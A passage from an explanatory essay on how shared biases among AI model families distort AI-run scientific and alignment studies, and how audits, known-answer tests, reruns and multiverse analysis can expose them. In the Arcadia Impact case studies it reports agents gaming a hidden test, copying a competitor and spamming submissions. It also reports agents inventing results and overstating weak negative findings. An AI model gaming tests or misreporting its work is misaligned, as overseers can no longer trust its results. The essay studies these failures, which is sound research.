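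Miao and colleagues split the variance for a single question differently:

total variance = average sampling variance within an analysis + variance between analyses

An ordinary standard error covers the sampling part, which is how far an estimate would move if the same analysis were run on new data. The other part is how far it would move if someone analysed the same data differently. To estimate this second part, Miao and colleagues had Claude agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral personas log every specification they tried on the immigration data. An AI reviewer removed the specifications with major errors, which left 4,392. The middle 95 percent of estimates from the remaining specifications spanned 0.040, while the confidence interval from a single analysis was 0.014 wide on average.

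They also use this distribution to judge individual results. Their *m-value* is twice the share of logged specifications that are at least as extreme as the reported result, in the same direction. Of 897 human specifications, 13.5 percent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent expected from random draws from the distribution.

This split has no term for model family. If Claude's defaults pushed every estimate down, the whole distribution would shift without changing width. Miao and colleagues partly addressed this by rebuilding the distribution with Codex running GPT-5.4, which put the human results in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). The two developers' agents therefore seem to cover a similar range on this question, but they would also do so if they shared a bias. The original distribution cost about $100 to build.

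A family effect is always relative to the other families in the comparison, so if Y and Z leaned the same way as X, X would look normal. A bias that all three share is part of the overall average of 9, and no comparison among them can separate it from the truth. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that whether models seem to agree too much depends on which models and questions a researcher includes and on what the researcher counts as independence.

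### An audit of the choices

A community can also compare the executors' choices directly. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, describe a method that finds forks by reading the code of many analyses, without a list of expected choices. They tried it on 204 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5, taken from Bertran and colleagues' experiment, of whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. They added 19 human analyses of the same data. The method has five stages:

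1. **Segment.** A Claude model assigns each line of a script either to a decision or to a category such as plotting. It then links the decisions to sentences in the written report.
2. **Canonicalize.** The model merges different descriptions of the same action into one option. Two descriptions belong together if swapping them would not change what the analysis did.
3. **Organize.** Options become rivals at one fork if a competent analyst could not take both in the same script. If two options keep appearing together, the software separates them.
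4. **Plot.** A viewer displays each fork, the share of analyses behind each option and the relevant code. It hides which option leads to which result, so that a reviewer cannot choose by outcome.
5. **Evaluate.** Checks run throughout, and a person settles the doubtful merges.

The 223 analyses contained 3,946 decisions, which the method reduced to 777 options at 317 forks. Balaji and colleagues call 17 of the forks pivotal. Each of these came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and had an effective number of options above 1.5. The effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the options' squared shares, so an even split between two options gives 2 and a 90–10 split gives about 1.2.

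A search for shared bias needs a different filter, one that finds forks where nearly all analyses took the same option. ForkSCOPE's measure can hide these forks because it counts "never reached this fork" as an option. If 60 percent of analyses reach a fork and all of them take the same option, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and the effective number of options is 1.9, so the fork would pass as contested. An auditor should instead calculate the shares only among the analyses that reached the fork, separately for each family, and list the forks where one option has a share of, say, 90 percent or more.

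The next step is to rerun a few studies with the other option, because many defaults will make no difference. But in Miao and colleagues' data, specifications that measured immigration by the share of foreign-born residents mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used recent changes mostly gave positive ones, so a default for that choice could bias a whole literature.

The audit cannot detect an analytic choice if every executor made it the same way. All 150 agents in the stock-market study fitted a trend line, so their code alone would make this look like a routine step with no alternative. Comparing it with scripts from people or other model families can reveal the missing alternative. An agent can also list alternatives that nobody tried. In Gao and Xiao's later work, one agent did this for ten published management papers, another rejected invalid options, and a third ran a selection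 of the rest. In two of the papers, none of the valid specifications supported the published conclusion. The process cost $28 to $96 per paper. It would still miss any alternative that no agent proposed.

ForkSCOPE also relies on Claude to read Claude's work, so it may overlook choices that Claude models habitually make. About 7 to 9 percent of decisions were *silent*, meaning they were in the code but not in the report, and changing the reading model from Opus to Sonnet roughly doubled that rate in one comparison. The number of forks varied from 281 to 317 on identical input, mostly because of differences in rarely visited forks. All 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached were the same in two complete rebuilds. The audit cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis.

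### Studies with a known answer

A research community can detect a bias common to all AI executors only by testing them on a study whose right answer the organisers know, or by comparing their results with those of people who worked without AI.

The easiest test data with a known answer to construct are data with no effect. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments in which the treatment did nothing. A model could try ten ways of adjusting the data and saw the estimate and p-value each time. A sound procedure would produce false positives in 5 percent of experiments, but the models' rates were between 9.6 and 12.5 percent. All eleven erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so a crossed rerun would have found agreement and missed the bias. When the models had to choose each method before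 the next batch of data arrived, the rates fell to between 5.4 and 7.9 percent, which suggests that trying several adjustments and seeing their results was the main cause.

Researchers can also use null data to separate an executor's leaning from the evidence. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The pro- and anti-immigration agents still differed by 0.008, compared with 0.020 on the real data.

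In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) turned this into a routine check. They had Codex answer a yes-or-no question about a dataset 100 times on a scale from 0 to 100, then another 100 times after shuffling every column. A sound "yes" should average above 50 and differ clearly from the answers for the shuffled data. Five of eleven datasets met both conditions. On a dataset about schools, the average was 55.8, but the answers overlapped too much with those for the shuffled data.

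A null test misses any bias that appears only when there is a real effect. For instance, a judge model that overlooks a third of sycophantic replies would still correctly find no effect if training changed nothing. The organisers could expose this bias with a planted effect. They would assemble two sets of human-checked replies, with different shares of sycophantic ones, and see whether the executor reports the full difference. Rewolinski and colleagues planted effects of known strength in their datasets and confirmed that Codex's answers rose with the strength.

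Some controls test whether an executor makes no claim when the data can't support one. *CONFIRM* (2026) introduces NeuroClaimBench, a benchmark for brain-imaging agents. It includes comparisons between groups scanned at different sites, where any difference might come from the scanners. An alignment version could score the untrained model with one judge and the trained model with another.

Completed studies are a more realistic test, because the executor has to design the experiment too. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used 30 published studies of how language models behave. An agent received a study's question, datasets and evaluation criteria, but not its design or conclusion. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information is in a long input. The original study found that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end. An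 AI judge split the agent's conclusion into separate claims and matched them with the original findings. Four agents attempted each study three times, mostly in August 2025. The best scored 46.7 out of 100, and results varied widely between runs.

The original researchers tested whether a patient's race affects a model's medical predictions by removing all racial indicators from clinical notes, adding back a single label, and comparing the predictions. All four agents skipped the removal step in every run and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race. The agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so using a second developer's agent would not have revealed the missing control. Much newer models may do better on this task.

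A published study is a weaker test if the model already knows the result. Wang and colleagues found no consistent advantage on studies that appeared before a model's training data ended, but their samples were small. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested this more directly by editing the data behind 18 cell biology questions to support a different answer. Claude agents answered 95 percent of the original questions correctly, and 83 percent without seeing any data. With the edited data, they gave the answer it supported in only 61 percent of runs. GPT agents behaved similarly. On the ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with codes raised that rate from 58 to 93 percent, so the agents could usually interpret the evidence but often relied on what they had already learned. Executors that do this would push a literature towards its existing conclusions.

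*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) avoids published knowledge by placing Claude Code agents in invented universes with hidden laws. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses research that had not yet been published. It gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' results and rejected both. The agents had dismissed promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as findings. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness reproduced nearly all the failures. The graders knew the work was by AI, and two papers are a very small sample. But if the pattern is general, it would bias AI-run research towards reporting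 no effect, whichever developer's model did the work.

Having people run the analysis independently doesn't require an answer prepared in advance, but it is slow and expensive. Menkveld and colleagues' study of stock-index futures involved 343 researchers and, by Gao and Xiao's account, about 27 years of work. When people and AI systems get different results, as with the New Brunswick data, the difference doesn't show which side is wrong. If people share the bias, the results may not differ.

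### Adding up small deviations

A bias too small to notice in one study can be clear in fifty. If an executor's defaults shift every result by 2 points and each study has a standard error of 5, the shift is only 0.4 standard errors in a single study. The average of fifty deviations has a standard error of 5/√50, or 0.71, so the same shift would be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Counting how many deviations are positive is a less sensitive test. About 33 of the 50 would be positive, and a split at least that uneven has a probability of roughly 3 percent if both directions are equally likely.

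The method needs a quantity whose expected value is known. Differences between a study and its rerun should average zero, and so should differences between two copies of a model trained the same way with different seeds. Side effects are harder to interpret because their expected value is usually unknown. The ten falls in instruction-following in Anthropic's programme were probably real, and the bias lay in a rule that judged them all acceptable. Studies that share a baseline or a set of test prompts, as they did in that programme, also provide less evidence than the same number of independent studies.

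Pooling costs almost nothing if the studies report their numbers. A literature that records only "passed" has thrown away the evidence.

### What the studies have to publish

These tests require much more than a written report:

- **The exact model version.** Defaults can change between versions, as when GPT-5.2 dropped a method that earlier OpenAI models had often used. A model's name is not enough, because Balaji and colleagues found that a provider can point the same name at a newer model.
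- **The harness and every prompt.** Either can change a result as much as the model does.
- **The code, the raw scores and the models' outputs.** Only about 64 percent of the decisions in the red-card code could be recovered from the AI-written reports, and 53 percent from the human ones. With the outputs, another team can apply a different judge without repeating the training.
- **The logs and the abandoned runs.** Without them, nobody can tell whether a result was typical or the best of many attempts.

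Three case studies from Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, show how much researchers can learn from logs. In each, four to six Claude agents worked on a task for several hours, submitted results to a leaderboard and could read one another's work. A hidden test scored every submission. To see what an agent was doing, the researchers copied its conversation partway through and questioned the copy about its goals. A judge model then rated how well those goals and the agent's behaviour matched the researchers' intention.

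In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of associated concepts. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. But the check-ins and logs showed that one agent had abandoned its work to copy a competitor and another had begun optimising against the hidden test. A third had decided that the test was mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical entries, hoping for a lucky score. A paper describing only the final method would have left all of this out.

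The second run examined whether backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, could survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they built harder tests and found a method that worked. A rerun went much the same way. The logs were only partly useful, because the agents' descriptions of their work became steadily harder to understand and the researchers struggled to verify what the agents had done.

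In the remaining case, Claude Fable 5 agents had to gather evidence that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. The team then repeated the task with Claude Opus 4.8, a longer time limit and a different number of agents. Without any suggestion from the researchers, both groups chose the same main evidence, which was the share of changes to Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, that Claude had written. This was an unusual choice on an open-ended task, and only a comparison of the runs could have shown that both models made it. Agents from another developer did not attempt the task, so the choice may not be specific to Claude.

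The researcher had judged that rerun worthless, but the check-ins showed stretches of real research in it. People reading thousands of pages of logs tend to look for what they expect, and an agent can misreport its goals. Logs are most useful when someone compares them across many runs using a fixed set of questions.

### A plan for 200 studies

Suppose Family A has run 200 alignment studies with results on a common scale, such as percentage points of sycophancy. As in the averaging model, chance shifts a result by about 6 points. Suppose also that each family has a bias of about 3 points that varies from study to study, on top of any constant bias.

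The community draws 60 studies at random, balanced across topics and target models. Family A and two families from other developers, B and C, each run all 60 once from the original briefs, without access to the original results. The main comparison is A's average minus the average of B and C. One run has a variance of 6² + 3² = 45, so the difference in each study has a variance of 45 + 45/2 = 67.5. The standard error over 60 studies is √(67.5/60), or 1.06 points. A test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors, or 3.0 points.

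| Studies rerun | Runs by three families | Detectable difference | If chance shifts results by only 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 5.1 points | 3.3 points |
| 40 | 120 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 180 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 300 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 600 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Spreading runs over more studies is better than repeating the same studies. With 360 runs, the smallest detectable difference is 2.1 points if each family runs 120 studies once, and 2.3 points if each family runs 60 studies twice. A few repeats are still necessary to check the assumption about chance.

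The community could also compare the same 60 runs by Family A with the original results. If the originals were more favourable by about 3 points or more, the community would probably detect the difference, and selective reporting would be a likely cause. Repeating 20 of the studies in a second harness, with all three families, would add 60 runs and let the community detect a harness effect of about 4 points.

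To detect a bias common to all three families, the community adds 40 studies with planted or zero effects, disguised as ordinary briefs. This takes 120 more runs and can detect a bias as small as about 2 points. Having human teams repeat 20 of the original studies without AI would cost much more and detect only gaps of about 5 points or more. The studies with known effects are therefore the better main test, and the human runs can help check whether those studies resemble real ones.

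The plan needs 360 AI runs, nearly twice as many as the original research. These would cost $3,600 at $10 each, but could cost $1.1 million with the budget that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents, not counting computing for experiments. For expensive studies, models from other families could reanalyse the stored outputs instead, although this would miss any default that affected how the AI system that ran the original study produced them.

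Even if A's average matched that of B and C, the 95 percent margin on the comparison would be about 2 points either way. A margin calculated from the spread of the 200 original results would be only 0.9 points, so a summary that quoted it would still overstate the precision of the comparison.

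## Which mix of executors guards against a shared bias

Rerunning 60 studies with three model families takes 180 runs, and few research groups could afford that for all of their work. They have to choose which part of the executor to vary. The experiments so far suggest this order, from the most likely to expose a shared bias to the least:

| What changes | What it can expose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
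| People make the choices without AI | Habits that all the AI models share | All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line to the stock-market data, while about 65 percent of human teams on a similar task did not |
| The developer | A family's own defaults | 34 of 35 Codex agents measured trading volume in shares, compared with 10 of 50 Claude Opus agents |
| The model within a family | One model's defaults | 87 percent of Sonnet agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, and no Opus agent did |
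| The harness | Rules and wording built into the software | One model's score moved by 11 points in a new harness, but on a test of performance rather than bias |
| The prompt or persona | Sensitivity to framing | Support for a hypothesis moved by 34 to 66 percentage points |
| The random sample | Scatter | Repeat runs differ, but not at forks where the model always makes the same choice |

The order of the second and third rows depends on the fork. On market efficiency, 71 percent of the Codex agents chose autocorrelation, so a group that had used only Sonnet would have learned more by adding Opus than by adding another developer's agent.

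### What an assigned persona changes

A persona is an attitude or belief that the prompt assigns to an agent. Varying the persona takes very little effort and can make agents disagree widely. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with two Claude models and two Qwen models. The three hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, that AI help slows programmers down, and that people who watch more television news have policy views closer to their stated ideology. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate in the prompt and assigned one of five personas. They told the agent that the hypothesis was implausible, took no position, told it that the hypothesis was plausible, asked it to look for supporting analyses within normal practice, or openly encouraged it to search for a significant result.

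The share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from the first persona to the last, by 34 percentage points on television news and 66 on programming. Most of the rise came from the two personas that asked for confirmation. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

Such a spread looks like the variety among independent teams, but it does not bring the average nearer the truth. In the averaging model, a persona adds another term, d, to each result:

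result = truth + c + b + d + e

If the personas are balanced, the d terms cancel and the average matches what a neutral prompt would give, which still includes the executor's own bias b and the common bias c. If they are not balanced, the average moves further off. Two of Bertran and colleagues' five personas sought confirmation and none sought refutation as actively, so an average over all five would lean towards support.

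A persona would help only if it made the agent drop a default that was biasing its results, and nobody can count on that. Personas are more useful for finding out which analytic choices can change an answer.

To trace how a belief gets into an analysis, Miao and colleagues gave Claude Code agents opposite beliefs on four questions, about immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the hundred to report. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same results on all four questions. The gap grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when they chose what to report.

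Miao and colleagues describe the final gap on immigration as 72 percent of the gap between human researchers with opposite politics. That comparison is shaky because Auspurg and Brüderl's corrections have since put the human gap in doubt. The growth in the agents' gap over the rounds is more useful, and suggests that fixing the whole analysis before any results are in would reduce this bias more than adding agents with the opposite belief. Fixing only the quantity to estimate left the gaps about the same.

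### Reviewers instead of second executors

A group might save money by having one model run the studies and another review them. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to audit every run, including those in which it had been the analyst. The auditor read the full record of each run and excluded about a third of the runs for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity.

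| Analyst model | Excluded, neutral persona | Excluded, persona told to search for significance | Excluded, all personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 48% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 57% | 26% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 84% | 48% |

Sonnet's own analyses had the lowest exclusion rate. Sonnet may have been the best analyst of the four, or the auditor may have accepted mistakes it would have made itself. Simple favouritism towards Claude models does not explain this well, because under the neutral persona the auditor excluded Haiku's runs as often as Qwen3 Coder's. It also excluded nearly half of its own model's runs when the prompt encouraged a search for significance.

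The bigger problem is that one model, Sonnet, decided what counted as valid for all four. Any blind spot it has therefore affects the whole sample, and it might even exclude analyses as odd because they avoid a questionable step it treats as normal.

Miao and colleagues used a reviewer from another developer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 running in Codex. It read a summary of each reported analysis, about as detailed as a published methods section, and found no major error in 137 of 160. Pass rates did not differ significantly between agents with opposite beliefs. At least two of three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics passed 31 of a sample of 40. The bias lay in which defensible analysis the agent chose to report, so a reader of the summary could not see it.

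Reviewers are better at finding plain mistakes. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the software developer paddo (2026) searched the logs for code changes that a second model had reviewed after Claude passed them. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51. This is only an anecdote, since another pass by Claude might have found many of the same bugs.

### A shared error that the brief can prevent

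In some cases a better brief would help, while a second developer's model or a second opinion would not help much. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risk. In one task, child protection staff decide whether to investigate a reported family, so they need to know how much danger a child would be in if nobody stepped in. But the records include children the agency helped, and the help may have lowered their later risk. A predictor trained on all the records can therefore rate a child as safe when the child was safe only because of the help. Under the study's assumptions, one remedy is to train only on cases without an intervention.

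| Setting | Correct without guidance, six earlier models | Correct without guidance, five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child protection | 0% | 23% |
| Health care | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100 percent of responses were correct. The newer models were nearly always correct even when the prompt described only the intervention and how staff would use the predictions.

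In a crossed rerun of the health-care task, both developers' models would have agreed almost perfectly on the wrong quantity. Reading their explanations would not have helped much either. In 57 percent of the child-protection responses that the newer models wrote without guidance, they acknowledged in the text that past decisions affect outcomes but did not account for this in the code.

An alignment study can have the same flaw. If a monitor blocked some of a model's harmful attempts, the logs will show less harm than the model would cause without the monitor. Including a warning about this in the brief costs much less than hiring a second executor, but whoever writes the brief must already be aware of the problem.

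### Analysts who adopt their agent's preferences

People rank first because they could reveal a habit that all AI models share. But most researchers now have access to an AI agent, and a person who works with one may adopt its defaults.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates causes and effects. The work came from Anthropic and its fellows programme. Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing synthetic data from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to extend or stop an advisory programme for farms. The analysis had four main forks, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

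- **Outcome.** Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating cost.
- **Comparison.** Adjust for existing differences between farms, or compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time.
- **Farms covered.** All members of the cooperative, or only the enrolled farms.
- **Weighting.** Count every farm equally, or weight farms by production.

At each fork, a coin flip decided which option the participant's agent would favour. The agent had instructions to make an honest case for that option and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants, who did not know about the coin flip or the instructions, chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

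The agent's assigned preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the assigned preferences predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. An agent that steers the intermediate choices can apparently determine much of the outcome.

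When participants justified their choices, 77 percent repeated one of the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39 percent of the decisions.

Do fifty people with the same AI assistant count as fifty independent analysts? A rough calculation suggests not. Suppose the agent settles 72 percent of choices and people make the rest on their own, agreeing with the agent half the time by chance. They would then choose its option 72 + 14 = 86 percent of the time, as in the experiment. If everyone's agent favours the same option, and unassisted people would have split evenly, two assisted people's choices have a correlation of 0.72², or 0.52. Putting this into the formula for effective votes gives:

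50/(1 + 49 × 0.52) = 1.9

At that fork, fifty assisted people would be equivalent to about two independent ones. The experiment assigned preferences at random, so their effects would cancel over many participants, but the effects of ordinary defaults would not. According to KIberblick, an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs.

The figure of two is probably too pessimistic, because an agent without instructions to argue for one side may influence people less. If it had half the influence, fifty people would count as about seven. The experiment also had only one task, and its participants knew the method but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis, and the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

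Banning AI from the human comparison could make the human analyses slower and more flawed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55 percent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes with AI. By contrast, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports that among 20 professionals who took a data-science hiring test with the same agent, those who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often accepted a less complete answer so that they could check the agent's work.

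As a compromise, people can write down their main analytic choices before they open the agent, then let it write the code. KIberblick reports that 60 percent of participants who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed, so the plan should be binding, or any change to it should be recorded with the reason. A study that reports "human replication" should also name the model the humans used.

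Anthropic has raised the wider concern that AI's analytical choices could shape what social science concludes. It is running a randomised experiment that gives researchers access to Claude Code. The experiment could show whether this access makes analyses more alike if Anthropic also compares the participants' analyses.

### Listing the forks in advance

A group can list the analytic choices and run them all, rather than rely on different executors to choose differently. Gao and Xiao applied a version of this method to ten management papers and call it *agentic multiverse analysis*. After the original estimates have been reproduced, one agent lists the possible choices. A second uses published criteria to reject invalid options and chooses the appropriate significance test, both before any new estimate exists. A third runs the remaining combinations. A fourth checks the code, and nobody reads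 the results until it has no objections left.

The output is the share of valid specifications that keep the published direction, the share that also remain statistically significant, and the analytic choices that change these outcomes. The ten papers yielded 1,755 estimates at a cost of less than $100 per paper. The published direction mostly held, but statistical significance often did not. In one paper, 95 percent of the valid specifications kept the published direction but only 3 percent stayed significant. Five of the ten papers included a robustness claim that their own data did not support.

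This deals with an executor that always takes the same option, because the executor no longer makes the choice. But the choice now depends on the agent that judges validity. In at least four of the ten papers, the decisive fork was how to calculate significance, such as whether to treat farms, firms or people in the same group as independent, and the agent had set that rule itself. Its rule may well have been right each time, but a mistaken default at this step would bias every assessment in the same direction. The validity check is therefore the best place for a model from a second developer, or for a person.

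The list of forks is another good place to use a second model. The second model should write its list before it sees the first one, and comparing the two gives a rough estimate of how many forks both missed. Suppose the first model lists 40 forks and the second lists 30, with 24 on both lists. The second model found 24 of the first model's 40, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the forks there are, the total is 30/0.6, or 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. This is probably an underestimate, because two models that tend to overlook the same forks will have lists that overlap more than independent lists would.

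In alignment research, the compute needed to vary the forks depends on which ones require new training. In the example of a sycophancy study with six forks, only the number of seeds requires training more models. Researchers can vary the test set by collecting new answers from the models they already have, and can vary the judge, the exclusion rule and the success rule by rescoring stored answers. A fork in the training method takes more compute because each option needs its own training runs.

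### When a less accurate family still helps

The most natural objection to adding a second model family is that a weaker model could increase the total error if the group already uses the best one available.

Suppose two families share the work equally, over so many studies that scatter no longer matters. Their biases have typical sizes t₁ and t₂ and correlation ρ. The error variance of the average is:

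(t₁² + t₂² + 2ρt₁t₂)/4

This is smaller than t₁², the variance with the first family alone, if t₂/t₁ is less than √(ρ² + 3) − ρ. Unequal shares are better when one family is worse. With the best weights, adding the second family lowers the variance whenever t₂/t₁ is less than 1/ρ.

| Correlation between the biases | Second family's bias can be this many times larger, equal shares | With the best weights |
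|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | Any size |
| 0.4 | 1.38 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.25 |

Nobody has measured ρ for alignment studies. The nearest available figures are correlations of roughly 0.4 between different model families' errors on quiz questions, and these may be a poor guide to analytic choices.

The gain is small even when the condition holds. If the first family's bias is typically 3 points, the second's is 4 and the correlation is 0.4, equal shares reduce the error from 3.0 to 2.9 points and the best weights reduce it to 2.8. Scatter can cancel this gain. With fifty studies and scatter of 6 points for the first family and 9 for the second, the equal mixture has the same typical error as the first family alone, 3.1 points. The formula also assumes that each bias is equally likely to be positive or negative. Averaging will not remove a bias with a predictable direction, such as that of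 a weak model that labels data carelessly, which tends to make effects look smaller.

The better argument for the second family is that it makes the bias visible. In the same example, the two families' results would typically differ by 3.9 points. A gap of that size gives the researchers reason to look for a fork where the families choose different options. If they find it and can settle which option is right, they may remove most of the bias instead of a tenth of it.

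The condition for a reviewer is different, because a reviewer helps by rejecting false claims. When an executor and a reviewer from the same family each accepted 10 percent of false claims, the reviewer missed 42 percent of the executor's errors, according to Gorbett and colleagues' formula. A reviewer from another family could accept nearly 15 percent of false claims on its own and still miss no more than 42 percent of the executor's errors.

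### Cost, confidentiality and comparability

If training makes full reruns too expensive, a group can have a second model family rerun a random sample of the studies and rescore stored outputs for the rest. The group should draw the sample before it knows the results. Otherwise it will tend to rerun studies with surprising results and skip those with results it welcomes.

Confidentiality is a harder problem for an AI company. A study of an unreleased model may contain its outputs, details of its training and examples of how to make it misbehave, and the company will not want to send these to a competitor's servers. It can instead run a model with public weights, such as a Qwen model, on its own computers. That model may be weaker than the company's own, but the calculation above shows that a somewhat weaker model can still be useful, especially for exposing forks.

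Outside evaluators could do the reruns instead, but they would need more than finished reports and staff interviews. They would need the original briefs, the stored outputs, a harness that accepts another developer's model, permission to run that model on the company's data, and the right to publish at least the size and direction of any gap between model families. An evaluator who relied on the company's own model to plan the reanalysis would be in the same position as the farm analysts, and could confirm the company's defaults without noticing.

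Uniform methods also have a good case. If a laboratory tests every new model with the same judge and rules, a constant bias cancels out when the laboratory compares one model with the next. Using Claude for this year's tests and GPT for next year's would confound the comparison, because a change in the results could come from either the tested model or the executor. Giving each family its own research topics causes the same problem. It is better to keep one standard method for the whole series and have a second family run a subset of the same tests. The subset also provides a check on whether the bias is constant, which it may not be if newer models misbehave in subtler ways.

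### Reporting a disagreement without a vote

Averaging or voting can't resolve a disagreement between executors that measured different things. Claude agents that measured trading volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1 percent a year, while those that measured it in shares found a fall of 4.6 percent. The average, a rise of 0.75 percent, describes neither measure, and a majority vote would have selected whichever unit more agents happened to choose.

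Researchers can often find the source of a disagreement by swapping one choice at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that Family X finds that a training method reduced sycophancy by 8 points and Family Y finds 2, and that they used different judge models. Rescoring both sets of answers with both judges gives:

| | X's judge | Y's judge |
|---|---|---|
| X's experiment | 8 | 3 |
| Y's experiment | 7 | 2 |

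The choice of judge accounts for 5 of the 6 points and everything else for 1. People can then label a few hundred replies on which the judges differ. If one judge is plainly missing sycophantic replies, the group should correct the result and check its earlier studies for the same fault. If the judges use different but reasonable definitions of sycophancy, labelling will not resolve the difference. The group should then report both figures, explain what each one measures, and state whether the choice would change a decision that depends on the study.

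Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing any AI-generated analysis with its exact prompts and the range of results across specifications. To help readers detect a shared bias, the report should also give results separately for each model family. In the example, every high figure came from the same judge, but a pooled range of 2 to 8 points would look like ordinary uncertainty.
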